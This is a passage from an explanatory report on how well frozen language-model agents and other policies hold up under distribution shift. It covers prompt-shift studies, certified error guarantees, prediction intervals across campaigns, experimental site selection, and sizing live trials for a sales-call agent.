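Recent examples can also make retraining more effective. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to identify the type of weakness described in software vulnerability reports. With the same number of labelled examples, accuracy on the next year's reports averaged 2.63 points higher when the model was trained on only the latest year than when it was trained on all earlier years. But when they trained models further on a single year of scientific papers, the latest year worked best in only 12 of 18 cases.

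### Newer prompts and different users

A later campaign may reach different people, so the customers can change as well as the period. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared these two kinds of change using WildChat, a public collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned three open models on each of 27 sets of requests and replies, which gave 81 models. They tested these models in 192 situations where the new requests came from a later period, a different group of users or a different place.

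In each situation, the mismatched model was compared with one trained on requests from the same source as the test. Both started from the same base model and trained on the same number of examples, and GPT-4o judged which model's reply was better. This is close to comparing a frozen agent with a retrained one. The figures below are averages over the three base models. MAUVE measures how similar two sets of text are, and random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

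| What differed | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won | Tied | Similarity of requests (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Location | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

The paper's abstract describes these results as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the share of comparisons that the mismatched models lost, averaged over the three kinds of change. It doesn't mean that their replies became 73% worse, since a model could lose that many comparisons by small margins. For requests from a later period, the mismatched model still won 37% of the time, although it tended to do worse as the gap grew.

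In the table, new users and places seem to reduce performance far more than the passage of time does, but the design explains part of this difference. In the time comparisons, the matched model trained on requests from all months up to the test month. If the mismatched model trained on the first four months and both were tested on the eighth, about half of the matched model's training examples came from those same four months. In the other comparisons, the two models' training data had no users or places in common, so it differed much more.

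The matched models may also have had an unfair advantage with user groups, because the same people could appear in both the training and test data, even though Seegmiller and Preum kept the test requests themselves out of training. They note that heavy users often send the same template with small changes. A model trained on a template and GPT's reply to it has an advantage that it wouldn't have with new people, even from the same group. Putting all of each person's requests in either the training or the test data would show how much of the 87% comes from repetition.

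Even with those reservations, the comparison between user groups should concern a firm that moves a model to a new customer base. Requests from different user groups were slightly more alike, as measured by MAUVE, than requests from different periods, yet models mismatched by user group lost twice as often as models mismatched by period. A firm that measured only the similarity between its old and new conversations would have expected the change of user group to do less harm.

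### When a guarantee goes out of date

Some systems act only when they are confident enough, and their developers use a sample of labelled cases to provide a statistical guarantee that, for example, at least 90% of those actions are correct. A firm could ask for the same kind of guarantee on its agent's decisions to quit, but it would apply only to cases like those in the sample.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied what happens to such a guarantee when the data change. Let n be the number of cases on which the system acted, E the number it got wrong, α the highest acceptable error rate and δ the accepted risk of certifying a system that is not good enough. The system passes if

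P(E or fewer errors in n cases, when the true error rate is α) ≤ δ

With α = 10% and δ = 5%, a system that makes no errors needs at least 29 cases to pass, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. A system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 cases to have an 80% chance of passing. The number rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the 10% limit. A firm that wants separate guarantees for 50 groups needs 450 cases per group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

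The researchers then made controlled changes to a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Some requests are outside the assistant's scope, and it should not try to act on them. These made up about 6% of the original collection. When the researchers raised that to 30%, which is a label shift, the share of correct actions fell to 75.3%, below the 90% target.

Reweighting the old sample to match the new mix fixed this failure without new labels. It raised the share of correct actions to 93.5%, but the stricter system acted on only 45.5% of requests. The reweighting also used the exact new proportions, which a firm wouldn't know. When the researchers estimated those proportions from the new requests, the system acted on 68.7% of requests but was right only 86.7% of the time, still below the target.

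To simulate conditional shift, the researchers left the requests unchanged and turned some of the system's confident, correct answers into errors. Reweighting can't help here, because every weight would be 1 when the requests are the same. At a severity of 5%, new labels restored the share of correct actions to 91.3%, but the system then acted on only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, it never passed the test again and stopped acting altogether.

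A firm that checks a sample of incoming cases may still not notice such a change in time. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that obtained labels for 5% of the traffic. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a conditional shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time. Tighter monitoring would catch more but cost more, and the system would already have acted on many of the affected cases before the monitor raised an alarm.

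These changes show why the right response to a shift depends on its type. They were artificial and made to one data set, so they don't show how often each type occurs in practice. In the sales study, label shift alone can't explain the additional lost sales, so adjusting the agent for the second campaign's lower success rate probably wouldn't have recovered those sales.

### What the results have in common

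How well a frozen model or policy did seems to depend more on what people were being asked to respond to than on how much time had passed. The ranking of the catalogue policies held for a full year, while the Reddit models failed within data sets covering a similar period. A customer who buys more after getting a catalogue will probably do so again the next year, but what is popular on Reddit may change from one month to the next. The sales agent falls between the two because the ways people show interest on the phone change slowly, but a single price cut can change their reasons for switching supplier.

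Visible changes in the inputs don't reliably predict whether a model will keep working either. Frequent words on WallStreetBets stayed the same while the models failed, and user groups with fairly similar requests needed quite different models. The repeated experiments across 65 sites were more encouraging, but they relied on a common scale for measured and unmeasured differences, and it isn't clear what scale would be right for conversations.

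The ranking of policies sometimes held up better on later data than the predictions of their benefits. The best pricing rule stayed the best although its gain fell, and the three-point stopping agent stayed ahead of the two-point one although both lost more than half their gains. But in the promotion experiments, the leading methods lost their advantage when conditions changed.

Averaging these results would not show how often frozen policies succeed, because researchers choose what to test and publish. A firm whose policy failed on the next campaign has little reason to report it, which would make published policies look more durable than they are. The bias can also go the other way. Cvejoski and colleagues were presenting a remedy for models that fail over time, which would be unnecessary on data where ordinary models did well. Seegmiller and Preum were presenting a way to measure the harm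 done by changing prompts, which is more interesting if the harm is large.

The studies also differ from the firm's problem. Only the sales-call study tested a frozen language model that decides how to treat later customers, patients or students. The others tested pricing and targeting policies that were not language models, or language models that predicted text, answered questions or classified requests.

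## What would a stronger test than one later campaign look like?

The second sales campaign supplied 8,334 calls, but it was only one campaign. Another 10,000 calls from the same month would have given a more precise measure of the agent's gain in that month, but would not have shown how much the gain varies between campaigns. That variation makes the gain in a third campaign hard to predict.

### More calls or more campaigns

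Suppose a firm uses the gain measured in one campaign as its forecast for the next. If τ is the standard deviation of the true gain across campaigns and e is the standard error of the measured gain, then

variance of the forecast error = 2τ² + e²

τ² counts twice because both campaigns can differ from the average. With invented values of 6 points for τ and 3 for e, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 9 points. Recording four times as many calls halves e but reduces that standard deviation only to 8.6 points.

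A programme's effect can vary widely between settings even when the programme hardly changes. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used 111 randomised trials of the same letter, in which the company Opower compared a household's electricity use with its neighbours'. The trials averaged about 77,000 households each, yet the savings ranged from 0.50% to 2.63%. Their standard deviation was 0.45 percentage points, while the average standard error was only 0.18. In the 65-site replication data from *Beyond Reweighting*, forecasts that treated all sites as identical also missed too often.

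### A prediction interval for the next campaign

Suppose a firm tests the frozen agent on k later campaigns. If their gains and the next one come from the same normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the next measured gain is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here s is the standard deviation of the k gains, and t is the critical value of the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the next campaign's gain differing from the average, and the 1/k accounts for uncertainty about the average.

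Suppose three campaigns had gains of 10%, 16% and 22% (invented figures). The mean is 16%, the standard deviation s is 6 points and t is 4.30, so the 95% prediction interval for a fourth campaign is 16 ± 29.8, or about −14% to 46%. The firm still can't rule out a loss in the fourth campaign, even though each of the first three gained at least 10%.

One campaign can't give an interval, because a single result has no spread and calculating s would mean dividing by k − 1, which is zero. The sales study has only one later campaign, since its 37% gain comes from the campaign used to train the agent. If the mean stayed at 16% and s at 6 points, more campaigns would narrow the interval as follows.

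| Later campaigns tested | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | −77% to 109% |
| 3 | −14% to 46% |
| 5 | −2% to 34% |
| 7 | 0% to 32% |
| 10 | 2% to 30% |
| Unlimited | 4% to 28% |

Most of the improvement comes by the fifth campaign.

Researchers who combine medical studies use a similar interval, and *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* applies it to a model's performance in "a new but similar study". These researchers first separate the true spread from each study's sampling error. They also use k − 2 degrees of freedom, which *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes as an ad hoc allowance for uncertainty about the spread. With three campaigns, that choice would raise t to 12.7 and make the interval too wide to be useful.

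The 95% is also only an average over possible data sets, as defined in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. If the three gains were 15%, 16% and 17%, the interval would be 11% to 21%. But if the true mean were 16% and the true spread 6 points, only about 60% of future campaigns would fall inside it.

A firm that only wants to know whether the agent helps can use a less demanding test. It can pick campaigns that differ as much as possible, including one it expects to be very hard for the agent. If the gain is clearly positive in all of them, and the next campaign's true gain lies between the lowest and the highest, that gain is positive too. Nobody can prove the second condition in advance, but managers can debate whether the next campaign is more extreme than any they have tested.

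### What the second campaign varied

Social scientists often distinguish four reasons a result might not hold elsewhere: the population, treatment, outcome or context may differ. The second sales campaign mainly varied the population.

| | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | Sub-brand customers; 122 of 153 salespeople new | All customers were the firm's own mobile subscribers |
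| Treatments | Nothing | The researchers applied the agent to finished calls, and nobody acted on its decisions |
| Outcomes | Nothing | Sales and call time, but not complaints or cancelled contracts |
| Contexts | Six months had passed | One firm, one language, a similar offer |

The treatment row is the largest gap, because a firm would be buying an agent that interrupts people at work.

It also matters whether a characteristic varied within a campaign or only between campaigns. Each campaign had many salespeople, so the firm can compare salespeople within a campaign. But the firm called only one brand's customers in each campaign. Calling both brands' customers in a later campaign would let the firm compare the brands in the same month and then predict results for a different mix of the two.

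### Fixing the protocol before seeing outcomes

The easiest improvement is to register a protocol before anyone looks at the later outcomes. The protocol should freeze the policy and specify the agent to test, the definition of a sale, the minimum call length, the main measure and the result that would count as success.

The same result can look good or bad depending on the measure, so a firm that chose its measure after seeing the results could present them either way. On the second campaign, the three-point agent kept 68% of sales, but gained 16% by the study's measure and 30% in sales per hour.

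In a replay the outcomes already exist, so someone could look at them before the agent's decisions are recorded. To prevent this, one person can run the agent and store its dated decisions before another person adds the sales records. The firm should also commit in the protocol to keeping the result, whatever it is, because failed tests otherwise tend to be discarded.

### Choosing which campaigns to test

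Several later campaigns are a better test than one only if the firm doesn't pick the promising ones. In Allcott's formal analysis, extrapolating from one site to another requires the effect to be the same in both, which is rarely plausible. The effects can differ when extrapolating from many sites to many others, as long as the choice of sites is unrelated to how well the programme works there.

In the Opower trials, Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101. The actual average was 1.26%, and the predictions were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, even after he adjusted for differences between households. Areas with richer and more environmentally minded customers had adopted the programme earlier and responded to it more. Many electricity companies had also started with their heaviest users, who had more to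 save.

This could happen without anyone cheating, because it makes sense to start a programme where it will do the most good. A sales firm would do the same if it first tried the agent with its keenest managers.

One remedy is to choose campaigns at random. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) discusses dividing sites into similar groups and drawing sites from each. If a site refuses, the researchers replace it with another from the same group. However, researchers rarely have good data at the planning stage on what makes sites respond differently.

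Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, argue that choosing sites at random wastes scarce experiments. They had to decide which of hundreds of migration routes in South Asia to use for testing a mobile-banking programme. By their calculations, a test on one randomly chosen route could be worth almost nothing. Testing where they expected the largest effect, and assuming the result held everywhere, could be worse than not testing. The best places to test were typical routes where the answer was uncertain. These comparisons use the researchers' own model of how effects vary, which gave an advantage to the sites that model selected.

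Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, propose a method that needs less information. It requires only a limit on how much the effect could differ between each pair of sites. It treats that limit as the distance between them and chooses the test sites with the smallest total distance to the places where the policy will be used. In an invented example, a firm plans three campaigns. The gain in a main-brand test could differ from the gains in those campaigns by up to 5, 15 and 20 points, and the gain in a sub-brand test by up to 12, 4 and 10. If the firm can run only one test, it should choose the sub-brand, because its distances add up to 26 points instead of 40. If it can run both, it should use the nearer test for each campaign, which lowers the total to 19. Montiel Olea and colleagues also show that when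 effects may differ widely, relying on the nearest test can be better than averaging all the tests.

*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) recommends first naming the specific threats, then choosing sites to guard against them. For the sales agent, one such threat is a campaign staffed almost entirely by newcomers.

These methods matter most for live trials, which are expensive. Replays are cheap enough that the firm can test every campaign in a fixed period, such as the next year, instead of choosing among them. For the existing GPT-4.1 agent, that period would have to be in the past, because OpenAI's shutdown date of 14 January 2027 leaves no time for new campaigns.

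### A retrained agent in every campaign

Testing a retrained agent and the unchanged one on the same later calls shows what the firm loses by not retraining. If the test is repeated over several campaigns, much of the variation between campaigns cancels in the comparison, because a hard campaign usually lowers both agents' results.

Suppose the frozen agent gains 10%, 16% and 22% in three campaigns, and retrained agents gain 15%, 22% and 26%. The differences are 5, 6 and 4 points, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The prediction interval for the next difference is 0 to 10 points, while the interval for the frozen agent's next gain is −14% to 46%. The firm could therefore know fairly well how much retraining adds and still be unsure how much the agent will gain in the next campaign.

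### Crossing staff with customers

In the sales study, new staff and new customers arrived together. The firm could separate them by running one campaign in which returning and new salespeople both call customers of both brands, with leads assigned at random within each brand. All four combinations would then face the same month, offer and competitors. With invented figures for the share of sales kept:

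| | Main-brand customers | Sub-brand customers |
|---|---|---|
| Returning staff | A = 84% | B = 76% |
| New staff | C = 80% | D = 64% |

Three contrasts answer the main questions:

- staff effect = ½ × [(C − A) + (D − B)] = −8 points
- customer effect = ½ × [(B − A) + (D − C)] = −12 points
- interaction = (D − B) − (C − A) = −8 points

The first two effects add up to the 20-point difference between A and D. The interaction is that the agent loses 4 points with new staff when the customers are the main brand's, but 12 when they are the sub-brand's. Keeping experienced salespeople for the sub-brand would avoid the worst combination. Comparing cell A with the same salespeople's reserved calls from the first campaign shows how much changed over time with the staff and brand held constant.

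Random assignment of leads breaks the link between new staff and new customers, but it doesn't make newcomers and returning staff alike in other ways. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of social scientists, warns that an unmeasured factor may explain why an effect differs between groups that weren't randomly assigned. Newcomers may be younger or have had different training. The contrast measures the effect of using this group of newcomers, whatever causes that effect.

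Detecting an interaction also takes a lot of data. With 405 sales split evenly among the four cells, the standard error is about 4 points for the staff and customer effects and 8 for the interaction, even if each salesperson's sales are independent. For an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point interaction, the firm would need about 3,500 sales, or more than eight campaigns of that size, and the returning staff would have to make half of those sales.

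### The same programme under different management

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) shows how much a programme's results can depend on who runs it. The researchers randomly assigned 192 primary schools to three groups of 64. One group received no extra teacher. Schools in the other two could each hire a teacher on the same fixed-term contract, but the government ran the programme in one group and the charity World Vision ran it in the other.

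Pupils' test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations under World Vision, compared with schools that received no teacher, but by only 0.02 under the government, effectively zero. Bold and colleagues found that differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. The government paid salaries later and made fewer monitoring visits. It was also planning to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Teachers in the government group may therefore have stopped believing that their jobs depended on performance.

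The evidence is good but not conclusive. Without an adjustment for earlier test scores, the effects were 0.15 and 0.12, so most of the gap appears only after the adjustment. The researchers had reason to adjust because the government's schools happened to start with higher scores. Even with the adjustment, the gap is only 1.7 standard errors in one main analysis and 2.1 in another.

For a sales firm, the closest parallel is handing a campaign to an outside call centre. If the contractor is paid for each minute of talk, its managers have little reason to make staff follow advice to hang up. The language-model agent could then perform very well on a replay of their calls and still achieve nothing in use.

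The experiment also varied pay, hiring arrangements and training for school committees under each of the two managers. World Vision got its best results where schools did the hiring, and the government got its best where officials did. Each of those combinations had only four schools, and Bold and colleagues urge caution. But the national programme left out the committee training, and the experimental version most like it did worst. A firm could make the same mistake by testing an agent that advises staff and then launching one that cuts off calls.

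### How large a live trial has to be

A live trial measures reactions that a replay can't, but it is much less precise. The replay scores the agent and the staff on the same calls, whereas in a trial different people make different calls, and the number of sales in each group varies by chance.

Suppose the firm had given the agent to a random half of the second campaign's salespeople, and its true effect was to raise sales by 16%. The group without the agent would have made about 203 sales and the group with it about 235. The estimated gain would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the trial would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To raise that chance to 80%, the firm would need more than three campaigns of the same size. It would need still more if the salespeople in the two groups differed in skill.

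Randomising by shift removes most of the bias from differences in skill, because each salesperson works some shifts with the agent and some without. It also balances, across the two conditions, the tendency to shorten calls near the end of a shift. But habits learned with the agent can carry over to shifts without it and make the agent look less useful than it is, so randomising by salesperson is safer if the firm has enough staff.

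Even a good trial may not predict what happens when everyone uses the agent. Montiel Olea and colleagues treat every site as having two effects, one during the experiment and one after the policy expands. If half the staff use the agent, there may be plenty of people left to call, but if all the staff use it, the list could run out before the month ends.

Randomising a live trial makes the comparison fair within one campaign, but it doesn't show how the effect varies between campaigns. The strongest test would repeat the trial in several campaigns, with staff and customers crossed in each, though few firms would need to go that far.

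### When a test on records is enough

A replay takes few resources, so it is almost always worth doing first. Whether to follow it with a live trial depends on how often the firm will use the agent and how likely it is to do harm.

Suppose the firm plans N campaigns like the second one. The agent either adds 63 sales to each or loses 63 from each, and without a trial the firm would never find out which. A trial that gives the agent to half the staff for three campaigns would almost always show which is true. If the agent works, the trial costs about 95 sales, because half the staff go without it for three campaigns. If the agent does harm, the trial prevents most of the losses. On average, the trial pays for itself when

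chance that the agent does harm > 1.5 ÷ N

A 15% chance of harm is enough to justify the trial if the firm plans ten campaigns, but with four planned the chance must be at least 38%. If the firm expects to use the agent only once or twice more, the trial would cost more than it could save, and a replay result well above break-even is a reasonable basis for going ahead without it.

This calculation counts only sales. A firm that plans to cut jobs because the agent frees 217 hours should run a live trial first, since it can't easily rehire people if the time savings turn out not to be real. A live trial should also come first for a policy that chooses what to say, because a replay can't score it, and for one that ends calls where a mistake does more harm than a lost sale, such as calls to a medical advice line.
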